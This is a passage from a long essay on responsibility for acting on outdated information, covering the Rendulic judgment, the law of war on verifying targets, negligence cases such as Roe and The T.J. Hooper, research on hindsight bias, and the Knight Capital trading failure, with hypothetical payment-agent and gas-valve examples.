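The judges did not settle which of these dates matters. They asked whether Rendulic had acted honestly at the time of the "occurrence" of the devastation, which lasted for months, but then referred to "the decision made", as if he had made only one. If only 29 October counts, what he learned in November is irrelevant and the acquittal is easier to defend. If the later weeks also count, the judges should have asked why he left the whole order in force in late November, when he no longer expected an invasion from the east.

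Rendulic might have been able to explain why he did not cancel the order. A house on the coast could shelter troops who landed by sea as well as troops who marched in from Finland, and Piątkowski writes that it was clear only in January 1945 that the Red Army would never attack the German positions in Norway. The order also came from Hitler, so cancelling it would have meant defying him. But Rendulic called mid-November, more than two weeks after he had ordered the destruction, "the decisive period of time" for reconnaissance. If information from mid-November could still have been decisive, the order could presumably still have been changed.

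The tribunal's reasoning would have allowed it to look beyond 29 October. The judges reasoned that a commander who is away from headquarters is ordinarily responsible for whatever results from his own orders or general policy, but not for an emergency that required a new decision by somebody else, unless he approved of what was done once he heard about it. On that approach, a commander who issues a standing order remains responsible for it as long as people are carrying it out. A full inquiry into Finnmark would have covered what Rendulic knew on 29 October, what he learned afterwards, and whether he had a realistic chance to narrow the order. This is close to the interval rule described earlier for the unpaid invoice.

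### Reports that a general does not read

In the same judgment, the tribunal was much stricter about ignorance in the cases of Wilhelm List and Walter Kuntze, who had commanded German forces in the Balkans. Their troops had shot thousands of civilians in reprisal for partisan attacks. List said that he had been away from headquarters when many of the reports arrived and had not known about many of the killings. The tribunal held that a commander of occupied territory must obtain complete information about what happens there. If the reports he receives are inadequate, he must ask for more, and he cannot defend himself by saying that he failed to ask or did not read the reports he had.

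Kuntze claimed he had never heard of any action against Jews or Roma in his area, although reports sent to him described such actions. The judges replied that a commander "cannot close his eyes to what is going on around him". They sentenced him and Wilhelm List to life imprisonment, according to the record of the Nuremberg Trials Project.

The judges excused Rendulic's ignorance and condemned List's on the same day, but the two men's situations differed. Rendulic was uncertain about the plans of an enemy who was trying to hide them, in a place where darkness and cold had nearly stopped reconnaissance. List needed to know what his own troops were doing, and they were reporting it to him. His duty to find out also came from his role as governor of occupied territory, responsible for the lives of the people in it. Even so, the judges could have asked Rendulic about the reports that did reach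 him in November and what he did with them.

In the invoice example, the supplier's email resembles List's reports more than the Soviet war plans, because it had arrived at the business and somebody only had to open it. The comparison is limited, since List was on trial for mass killing and a small business owner has much less power to demand reports. But it shows that a rule against judging people in hindsight is compatible with a duty to read the information they have received.

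### From Nuremberg to Additional Protocol I

Sean Watts, a contributor to Hayashi and Lingaas's book, finds that the tribunal cited very little legal authority for its refusal to second-guess Rendulic. The judges referred in general terms to the customs of civilised nations and warned against putting international law in a "formalistic strait-jacket", but they did not identify a treaty or an established practice that contained the rule. The Lieber Institute reports that Watts nevertheless considers the rule well settled today, because states have since built it into treaties, national laws and military manuals. The flaws in Rendulic's trial do little to undermine the rule, since its authority now rests on what states did later.

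The most important of these treaties is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under article 52(2), an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building that is a lawful target can therefore become protected within days.

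Suppose that on Monday a commander approves an attack on a warehouse full of ammunition. On Wednesday the enemy moves the ammunition out, and displaced families move in. On Thursday the missile hits. By then the warehouse no longer contributes to military action, and Monday's approval does not change that.

Article 57 sets out what attackers must do to avoid such a mistake. They must take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout their operations. Before an attack, the people who plan or decide on it must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and must not launch the attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Even after an attack has been approved, it "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not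 military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

The duty to cancel is the closest the law of war comes to a rule about stale instructions. For the warehouse, Monday's approval holds only until somebody learns about the families. The rule does not specify who must cancel. It could be the commander, a staff officer who sees new pictures, or a pilot who sees children in the yard, which is a problem when no human is watching by the time the weapon strikes. The rule also does not define when something "becomes apparent". The duties to verify and to take constant care count against reading that phrase in favor of an attacker who looks away, because an attacker who stops looking has already breached them.

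None of this makes an attacker liable for every mistake. Several states attached declarations to the protocol about how their commanders should be judged. Under Germany's declaration, courts must assess the person responsible on "all information available to him at the relevant time", and hindsight is expressly ruled out. Britain's refers to commanders' assessment of information "from all sources which is reasonably available to them at the relevant time". Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain made similar declarations.

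Both texts, which Piątkowski quotes, refer to information available to a commander, not just what he knows, so an unread report can count against him. The British word "reasonably" sets a limit, since a fact buried in an archive may be available in theory but not to someone with ten minutes to decide. The British declaration also covers people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks. Read naturally, it sets a separate relevant time for each of them. The officer who launched the missile on Thursday without checking for updates might therefore have acted improperly, even if the commander who approved the warehouse as a target on Monday did not.

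The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia turned this into a test in December 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her". A careless attacker is therefore judged by what a reasonable person in the same circumstances could have expected. This is the *reasonable commander* test. It adds the word "reasonable", which was missing from the Finnmark passage, and applies it both to the information a commander should have gathered and to the conclusion drawn from it.

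The lawyer Yasmin Naqvi, another contributor to the book, writes that a commander who acts reasonably on the information available does not violate the law of war, even if the assessment turns out to be wrong. On Hayashi's account, attackers who make a mistake because they failed to check their information have acted unreasonably and in bad faith. In the warehouse case, the missile did not hit a lawful target, but whether anybody broke the law depends on what the attackers could have found out between Monday and Thursday. A spring-gun owner in the same position could not have used a reasonable mistake as a defence.

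### Attacks on unchecked information

Piątkowski applies the rule to the German bombing of Wieluń, a small Polish town, on 1 September 1939. Some writers have defended the bombing as an honest mistake based on intelligence about military activity nearby. Shortly before the raid, the dive-bomber unit sent two reconnaissance aircraft to make a final check of the area, but thick fog kept them from finding the town. The commander, Wolfram von Richthofen, let the bombers go without knowing the result. According to Polish investigators, there was no military activity there.

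Piątkowski argues that the rule does not cover this case. The attack was not urgent, the Germans had planned it in peacetime, and they could easily have checked the target. The two aircraft may have been looking only for anti-aircraft guns, but that would hardly help von Richthofen, because it would mean that nobody had tried to verify the target that morning.

The NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 is harder to judge, because the decision-makers had relied on others. The planners meant to hit a Yugoslav supply directorate, but their intelligence gave the wrong location, and American bombers hit the embassy and killed three people. A check against lists of protected buildings should have caught the error, but the lists still had the embassy at an address it had left several years earlier.

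A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal reviewed the case in 2000. It concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for having the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when another agency had given them the wrong information. Each conclusion is reasonable for the people it covers, but together they leave the fault with whoever should have updated the lists, who had not decided to attack anything.

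In Hayashi and Lingaas's book, Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale raise a similar problem about drone operators. An operator can hardly check all the data behind a target, and superiors may be withholding some of it. Whether the operator's belief is reasonable may therefore depend on how people higher up the chain of command formed theirs. Better technology makes more information available, so a court can expect a commander to know more, but Tae Hoon Kim's chapter notes that American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan still made elementary mistakes through negligence, poor judgment and fatigue.

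### Mistake, intent and command in the Rome Statute

A violation of the law of war is not automatically a crime. Under article 30 of the Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless the statute or the definition of the crime provides otherwise. Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. On the usual reading, recklessness is not enough. An officer who attacks the warehouse thinking there may be families inside does not clearly *know* that they are there.

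Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility "only if it negates the mental element required by the crime". When the crime requires knowledge, an honest mistake seems to be enough, however careless, because someone who carelessly believes that a warehouse is full of ammunition still does not know that it is full of families. Piątkowski reports that most scholars take this view, and that the final statute left out wilful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it. Up to 2013, no defendant had raised a mistake of fact before the International Criminal Court or the earlier tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, so the judges had not had to decide the question.

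Hayashi argues that the court should accept only reasonable mistakes, which would exclude wilful blindness and discourage commanders from recklessly using faulty information. These are good reasons for such a rule, but it is hard to find in the wording of article 32. Two parts of the law therefore differ on the old choice between "honestly" and "reasonably". The rules on conducting attacks require reasonableness, while the general rule on criminal guilt appears to require only honesty.

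Article 28 partly closes the gap for commanders. A military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew about the crimes, or "should have known" in the circumstances at the time, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. List's excuse about the reports would fail under this test, as it did in 1948. The test for civilian superiors is more lenient. They must have known about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, so failing to read a report might be enough to convict a general but not a minister.

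But article 28 applies only if the forces under the commander have committed a crime. If a missile crew fires at the warehouse knowing that families are inside, the general who ignored reports of such attacks may be guilty along with them. If the crew honestly believes an old target list, they have probably committed no crime under the statute, so the general is probably not responsible under article 28 either. Article 28 also does not apply if the weapon selects the target itself, because a machine cannot commit a crime. Even if no individual is guilty, the state may have broken its duty under article 57 to verify the target, and may owe reparation.

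## Foreseeability in twentieth-century tort and criminal law

In 1947, four months before the Nuremberg tribunal acquitted Rendulic, an anaesthetist at a hospital in Chesterfield gave two men spinal injections for minor operations, and the injections paralysed both from the waist down. When the men sued, the judges assessed the anaesthetist's conduct by what doctors knew in 1947, not by what they had learned since, much as the tribunal had judged Rendulic by the facts as they appeared in 1944. But in a negligence case, an honest mistake is a defence only if it was also reasonable.

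Negligence is the civil wrong of harming someone through carelessness. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a *duty* of care, *breached* it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused harm that was not too *remote*. Foreseeability matters at every stage. People owe a duty to those they can foresee injuring. They breach it by ignoring a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen and guarded against, and they pay only for kinds of harm that such a person would have foreseen. Courts are less willing to find a duty where the only loss is money, which is one reason the unpaid supplier in the invoice example would probably sue for the debt instead.

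### The knowledge of the time

The hospital at Chesterfield stored its anaesthetic in glass ampoules. A needle that touched the outside of an ampoule could carry an infection into the spine, so the anaesthetists had begun keeping the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant. Dr Graham, who gave the injections, knew that phenol would be very dangerous if it leaked in through a crack, and he inspected every ampoule before using it. He did not know that a crack could be too fine to see, and on 13 October 1947 he used two ampoules with such cracks. British anaesthetists first learned of this danger from a textbook published in 1951.

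In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal held that the anaesthetist, Dr Graham, had not been negligent. Lord Justice Denning said that "we must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". Lord Justice Morris considered both what Dr Graham knew and what a competent anaesthetist should have known, so a doctor could not have excused his ignorance by failing to read medical journals. Denning added that any hospital that continued the practice after the 1951 warning would be negligent, which meant that a routine could become careless without anyone changing it.

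Some hospitals dyed the phenol a deep colour, which would have revealed a leak, and Dr Graham had only to ask a nurse to add the dye. Lord Justice Somervell counted the ease of this precaution in Dr Graham's favour, because a doctor with any idea of the danger would have had every reason to take it.

Somebody on the staff had probably cracked the ampoules by handling them roughly. Denning thought this was careless but would not hold the hospital liable. A nurse who knocked two ampoules together could expect that she or the anaesthetist would spot any crack, so the worst she could foresee was some wasted anaesthetic. Denning treated duty, causation and remoteness as one question, whether the harm was within the risk that the carelessness had created. On this reasoning, a person who reasonably relies on a later check may not be responsible for what the check misses. An owner who sets up an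 agent on Monday might likewise argue that somebody was supposed to check the payment on Thursday, but that is hard to believe if the owner bought the agent to avoid such checks.

*Roe* was about general knowledge, the kind found in textbooks. The owner in the invoice example has that knowledge, since every business knows that suppliers change banks and that criminals steal account details. The owner just does not know that one of these things will happen to this supplier on Wednesday. This ignorance is a weaker excuse, because a reasonable person can prepare for an event without knowing when it will happen.

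### The kind of harm

On 30 October 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled a large amount of furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the ship sailed soon afterwards. The oil spread to a wharf about 600 feet away, where men were welding. The works manager stopped them, made enquiries, concluded that furnace oil would not catch fire in the open, and let them start again. Two days after the spill, molten metal from the wharf set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil. The fire spread to the oil and then to the wharf.

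In *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), furnace oil spilled from a ship caught fire and damaged a wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. They would still have been liable under *Re Polemis*, an English decision of 1921 that made a careless person pay for all the direct consequences, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, refused to follow *Polemis*. The spill had done a little foreseeable damage by clogging the wharf's slipways, but the judges thought it unjust that this should make anyone liable for an unforeseeable disaster. They wrote that "after the event even a fool is wise" and that responsibility depended only on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The wharf's owners could therefore recover only if a reasonable person would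 have foreseen damage by fire.

In 1966 the Privy Council considered the same fire again, in a claim by the owner of two ships that had been at the wharf, and found the *Wagon Mound*'s operators liable. The evidence in this second case showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known the oil could catch fire, if only rarely, and there was no good reason to run even a small risk by spilling it. The wharf's owners had little incentive to prove this in the first case, since their own men had kept welding above the oil. Courts decide what a defendant could have foreseen based on the evidence presented, so their findings can vary with who brings the claim.

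Foreseeability also depends on how a court describes the harm. In November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys aged eight and ten went exploring with one of the lamps, and the younger boy knocked it into the hole. The paraffin vapour exploded, and he fell in and was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, so the Scottish courts rejected his claim.

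In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords allowed the claim of a child burned by a workmen's lamp, because the workmen should have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child. Lord Reid held that defendants are not excused because the injuries were worse than anyone expected, or because a known source of danger "behaved in an unpredictable way". They escape liability only if the damage differs in kind from what they could have foreseen.

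Neither case gives a formula for deciding how broadly to define a kind of damage. The harm in Sydney was foreseeable if described as "damage to the wharf's business", because the oil clogged the slipways, but not if described as "damage by fire". For the invoice, the natural description is "payment into an account that the supplier no longer controls", which any business can foresee. The reason the supplier no longer controls the account, whether theft, a merger or a change of bank, should then make no difference. If the agent had deleted the supplier's tax records while paying, the owner could more plausibly argue that this was a different kind of harm.

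### Tugs without a radio

Nobody at the Chesterfield hospital could have learned about invisible cracks in time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* the missing information was broadcast by radio twice a day.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were taking coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York, each with three barges in tow. At about midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next day they met a gale off Atlantic City, and each tug lost its last barge. A weather station at Arlington broadcast forecasts at 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. The morning forecast had predicted shifting and increasing winds, and four other tows that received it or a similar one had taken shelter. The evening forecast was worse, predicting winds "becoming fresh to strong". The two masters missed it because the only radios on board were their own,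 which were not working.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the tug owner's defence that most of the trade did not supply radios either. Only one line did. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice in a trade is usually prudent but cannot settle whether an owner took enough care, because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. The barges were also unsound, so their owner recovered only half of its loss from the tugs.

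The masters were right to carry on, judging only by what they knew at midnight, because the sky was clear. They had no means of finding out more, and that was the fault of the owner, who had sent them to sea without a dependable radio. This reasoning is very close to the interval rule. The evening forecast went out about two hours before the tugs passed the breakwater, which was short notice but gave them enough time to turn in for shelter.

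Hand also considered whether the forecast would have changed anything. The master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have gone into port if he had heard it. Likewise, failing to fetch the supplier's email did no harm if the business owner would have ignored it. Hand stressed that a tug pulling half a mile of coal barges cannot manoeuvre easily, so it needs early warnings more than a more manoeuvrable vessel does. By the same reasoning, an agent that makes irreversible payments needs fresher information than one that only drafts letters.

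### What a check is worth

Fifteen years later Hand put a similar idea into algebra. The case arose in January 1944, when men from a tug loosened some lines in New York harbour and a barge called the *Anna C* broke adrift. The barge hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and sank with a cargo of flour. The bargee, who was supposed to look after it, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and had no excuse for staying away. If he had been aboard he would have found the leak, and two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat.

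In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit decided that the barge's owner was partly to blame. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the loss if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

B < P × L.

Judge Learned Hand accepted that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and held only that somebody should have been aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. The court then divided the damage according to what a bargee could have prevented. A bargee could not have stopped the collision, so the barge's owner could recover that part of the loss in full. The owner could recover only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking, which a bargee could have prevented.

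Suppose an agent is about to pay a $20,000 invoice, and one payment in a thousand goes to an account that has changed since the business recorded it. Phoning the supplier first costs $8 in staff time and catches nine out of ten of these errors. On average the call saves 0.001 × 0.9 × $20,000 = $18, which is more than it costs, so a reasonable business would make it. For a $2,000 invoice the average saving is only $1.80, and the business may skip the call. The average saving equals the cost of the call when the invoice is about $8,900.

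The supplier's email reporting stolen bank details raises P. The chance that the account on file is wrong might now be one in two, so a call before even the $2,000 payment saves about $900. The check was optional on Monday but is obligatory by Wednesday, provided somebody has read the email. Reading the mail is also a precaution. Like the radio in *The T.J. Hooper*, it is a cheap way to learn when a more expensive precaution is needed. If software can search the inbox for two cents per payment, and only one changed account in ten comes with a warning, the search still saves an average of 20 cents on the $2,000 invoice.

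In a real case, nobody has figures this neat. The estimate of P is especially shaky, because the court makes it after the accident.

### What hindsight does to a probability

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 2003, reports three experiments on students in Israel. In the first, each student read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the description. The other four groups each read a different outcome at the end, presented as what had happened, so three of them read a false report. Students who read only the description put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, students gave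 an outcome a higher probability if they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

In the second experiment, 80 other students read about an outcome and then had to answer as they would have without knowing it. Judges give jurors much the same task. The average gain was 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than in the first experiment. In the third, students guessed how people who did not know the outcome had answered, and overestimated those people's foresight by 8.7 points.

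Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the Gurkha text mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who read that Britain had won gave this sentence far more weight than other students did. Similarly, the supplier's email was one of many messages on Wednesday, but it may be the only one anybody discusses at a trial.

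Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether knowing the outcome changes how people judge a precaution. One group decided in advance whether a city should pay for someone to tend a bridge through the winter to guard against flooding. A second group got the same expert evidence in a trial held after a flood, and decided whether the city should have taken the precaution. A third group watched the same trial, but the judge ended it by warning them how hard it is to estimate the likelihood of something that has already happened. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the people judging in advance thought the city should hire bridge tenders, compared with 56.9% in the groups that knew about the flood. The judge's warning made no apparent difference.

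The Jury Expert, a publication for trial consultants, describes a similar experiment about a railway that spilled toxic chemicals. Of the people who judged in advance, 33% thought the railway should not be allowed to run. Of those who knew about the spill, 67% thought the company had been negligent to run it. The two groups answered slightly different questions, so the wording may account for some of the gap.

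Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports a study that found hindsight bias in professional judges' negligence decisions too. But Rachlinski and two colleagues later ran experiments with more than 900 American judges on whether the police had good enough grounds for a search, and the judges ruled in much the same way whether or not they knew what the search had turned up. Rulings on searches follow detailed precedents, which may leave less room for a general impression of risk.

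FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original experiments, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a moderate effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Studies in 2024 and 2025 did not find the effect, and the 2025 study concluded that the experiment replicates poorly. The average gain of about ten points is therefore not a reliable constant. The mock trials are better evidence for predicting what courts will do, because participants answered legal questions and the gaps were larger.

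A moderate bias could still reverse a verdict under the Hand formula. Fischhoff calculated that telling people an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. For a $5,000 invoice, phoning the supplier costs $8 and prevents an average loss of $4.50, so an owner who does not phone has acted reasonably. If hindsight doubles the court's estimate of the risk, the average loss prevented rises to $9 and the court would find the same owner negligent.

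### Telling a court to ignore the outcome

The instruction-time rule and the Rendulic rule both require a court to ignore how things turned out. Fischhoff's students could not do that when he asked them to, and the mock jurors did no better after a judge's warning. The rules are therefore likely to protect defendants less than their wording suggests. They are still worth having, because a judge who must give reasons under them has to identify supporting facts from Monday.

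Hindsight can sometimes be legitimate evidence. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, treats outcomes as possible evidence of how risky a decision was, and criticises courts for handling such evidence inconsistently. Suppose that half of all payment agents are well set up and misdirect one payment in 10,000, while the other half are badly set up and misdirect one in 100. If an agent misdirects its first payment, there is a 99% chance that it was badly set up. A court should take that into account, but it would still have to decide whether the owner could have known on Monday which kind of agent this was, and the misdirected payment doesn't help answer that.

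Researchers have tested few remedies. The warning in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment came at the end of the trial and failed. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) found a pre-jury instruction promising, so a warning may work better if jurors hear it before they have interpreted the events. Legal scholars have also suggested compensating for the bias by requiring stronger proof of negligence, lowering the standard of care or granting immunity, but all three would also protect careless defendants.

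Evidence from before the accident may help more than any instruction. In *The T.J. Hooper*, four masters had sheltered before anyone knew how bad the storm would be, so Hand did not have to imagine what a prudent master would have done with the forecast. He remarked that courts seldom have evidence like that. For a payment agent, the equivalent might be records of how many similar firms phoned before paying, or a note the owner wrote on Monday about the risks. The owner's memory would be a poor substitute. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

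### Intention, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

In a negligence claim, the court asks what a reasonable person would have foreseen, whereas for most serious crimes it asks what the accused actually foresaw.

In the gas-valve example, a manager who lets the schedule run in order to kill the repair crew *intends* their deaths. A manager who only wants the gas back on, but is practically certain that restoring it will kill them, acts with *knowledge* of that result. An English jury may treat foresight of a virtual certainty as intention. A manager who knowingly takes an unjustified risk with the crew is *reckless*, and one who never notices the risk is at most *negligent*. Even gross negligence is often a crime only if somebody has died.

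English judges have moved the line between recklessness and negligence. From 1981, a person who damaged property could be reckless without having thought about the risk, provided it was obvious. The House of Lords abandoned this test in *R v G* (2003), a case about two boys aged eleven and twelve who set fire to newspapers behind a shop. They expected the fire to burn itself out, but it did about £1 million of damage. The court held that a person is reckless only if they are aware of the risk. A manager who never opened the repair notice, and whose gas leak destroyed a building without hurting anybody, could therefore be guilty under the 1981 test but not under the 2003 one.

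Hindsight can distort judgments about whether a danger was foreseeable and whether the accused foresaw it, because courts make both after the event, when the danger looks more obvious than it was. A jury has no direct access to the accused's mind, so it will often infer what the accused foresaw from how obvious the danger looks at trial.

### When the guilty mind comes before the harm, or after it

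A crime normally requires the guilty state of mind and the guilty act to occur at the same time. Someone who plans a murder on Monday, gives up the idea, and accidentally runs over the intended victim on Thursday is not guilty of murder. Delegation makes this requirement harder to apply, because the person makes the decision earlier and may be thinking about something else when the harm occurs. Courts dealt with similar delays between decision and harm long before people could delegate to software.

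Courts sometimes base liability on an earlier fault. Emil Decina knew that he was subject to epileptic seizures. In March 1955 he drove alone through Buffalo, New York, had a seizure at the wheel, and killed four children. He was unconscious when the car hit them, but in *People v. Decina* (1956) New York's highest court upheld the charge of criminal negligence because he had chosen to drive knowing that a seizure could come at any time. Judge Desmond dissented, arguing that nobody can drive recklessly while unconscious. The majority's approach works only if the earlier choice was blameworthy, so it would not have applied if Decina had never had a seizure before that day.

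Courts may also treat several acts as one. In *Thabo Meli v R* (1954), a Privy Council case from what is now Lesotho, four men planned to kill another man and struck him on the head in a hut. Thinking he was dead, they rolled him over a low cliff to make his death look like an accident, and he died there of exposure. They argued that the blows meant to kill him had not done so, and that they believed he was already dead when they left him in the cold. The judges upheld the murder convictions because the acts formed one series carried out under a single plan, and the men's mistake about when he died was no defence.

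In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), Fagan was parking his car at a policeman's direction when he drove onto the officer's foot, perhaps by accident. When the officer told him to get off, Fagan swore at him, switched off the engine and was slow to move the car. The majority held that driving onto the foot and staying there was one continuing act, which became an assault when Fagan formed the guilty state of mind by deciding to stay. Mr Justice Bridge disagreed because he thought Fagan had not done anything after the wheel came to rest. Leaving a standing order in force, as Rendulic did, might count as continuing to give it on the majority's view, but would only be a failure to cancel it on Bridge's.

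In *R v Miller* (1983), a man squatting in an empty house fell asleep on a mattress while smoking. He woke to find it smouldering, did nothing about it, and moved to the next room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson, holding that anyone who accidentally creates a danger must take reasonable steps to deal with it once they become aware of it. This reasoning was simpler than treating him as still setting the fire when he walked away.

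### Leaving a process running

On the reasoning in *Miller*, a manager could commit a crime by doing nothing about the gas valve. Suppose the schedule was harmless when the manager set it on Monday. On Wednesday the manager reads that a crew will be in the pipe the next day, but goes home without sending the one command that would cancel the schedule. The manager created the danger, knows about it and can easily end it. If the crew die, the charge could be manslaughter, or murder if the manager was virtually certain that they would. If the software cannot stop a schedule, the manager would have to try something else, such as phoning the crew.

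A different manager might know on Monday that crews often enter the pipes with little warning, and still set the valve to open without any check for people inside. This manager resembles Decina, because the risk was already unjustified when the manager gave the instruction. Not having read Wednesday's notice would be a poor defence, because the manager had set the valve to open regardless of any such notice.

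The hardest case is a manager who had no particular reason for concern on Monday and carelessly left Wednesday's notice unread. *Miller* does not apply, because it requires awareness. The remaining charge in England would be manslaughter by gross negligence, and the courts have been lenient about information a defendant failed to collect. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist had failed to examine the back of a child's eyes, where she would have seen signs of the condition that later killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction. It held that the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had examined him properly.

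A civil court would instead ask what a defendant should have known. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the owner was liable because of what the masters would have known with a working radio. The manager with the unread notice could therefore have to compensate the crew's families without being guilty of manslaughter. Carelessly paying money into the wrong account, as with the misdirected invoice, is not ordinarily a crime at all.

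### Tracing responsibility back

Philosophers have a similar problem with moral blame. A very drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, yet hardly anyone would excuse the driver. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explain this by *tracing* the driver's responsibility back to the choice to drink, made while sober, when the driver could have foreseen where it might lead. The judges in *Decina* reasoned similarly.

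Manuel Vargas criticized this account in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). His best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who lays people off with casual cruelty and cannot see anything wrong with it. Jeff became this way on purpose as a teenager, because he noticed that jerks had more success with girls. Most people would blame Jeff for how he treats his staff, but tracing does not seem to support the blame, because as a teenager he could hardly have foreseen that he would one day lay people off. Vargas thinks such cases are common, because people often acquire habits and traits long before they could know the consequences. We may therefore be responsible for less than we suppose, or something other than tracing must explain why we are responsible.

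Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Triumph of Tracing* (2009) that Jeff did not need to foresee this particular layoff. He could have foreseen that a jerk would treat people badly, which is what he did. Lord Reid argued the same way about the burned child, and both arguments have the same weakness, because almost any harm was foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. The philosopher Matt King argues that the usual cases do not need tracing at all. On his view, the drunk driver was reckless to drink with a car waiting outside, and the crash is simply the result of that recklessness.

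*Culpable Ignorance* (1983), by Holly Smith, gives an older example that is closer to stale information. A doctor treats a premature baby with a high concentration of oxygen, which damages the baby's eyes. The doctor thinks the treatment is right, but would have known better after reading a recent medical journal. If the doctor is to blame, it must be at least partly for not reading the journal. Another doctor may have left the same journal unread but had no premature babies to treat. It is hard to say why the first doctor deserves more blame, since both made the same choice and only one was unlucky. The same is true of two business owners who never check their mail before an agent pays, if only one has a supplier who gets robbed. A civil court does not have to compare the owners, because nobody can sue the luckier one for a loss that never happened.

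## Trading programs and the programmer's knowledge, 2012 to 2020

When the New York stock market opened on 1 August 2012, a computer at the brokerage firm Knight Capital began following an instruction that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The trading lasted about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

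Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its features, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program but did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme and reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old on eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked. On that server, the reused setting switched on Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders long after the customers had all their shares.

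The program made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Power Peg was a stale instruction. Knight did not intend the trades, but the SEC did not have to show intent. Under the market access rule, a broker that trades directly on an exchange must keep controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, including controls that block erroneous orders. The SEC found that Knight had been breaking this rule since July 2011, more than a year before the bad trades. It called the violation wilful, which in American securities law means only that the firm knew what it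 was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

Much of the SEC's case concerned simple precautions. A second technician could have noticed the missed server. Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, citing the error "Power Peg disabled", but these were not designed as alerts and staff did not usually read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account passed it. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market reopened and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but still had no way to test whether its programs relied on stale data.

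The emails' significance is clearer in hindsight than it would have been that morning. The missing controls are better evidence, because anyone could have noticed their absence before the accident. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

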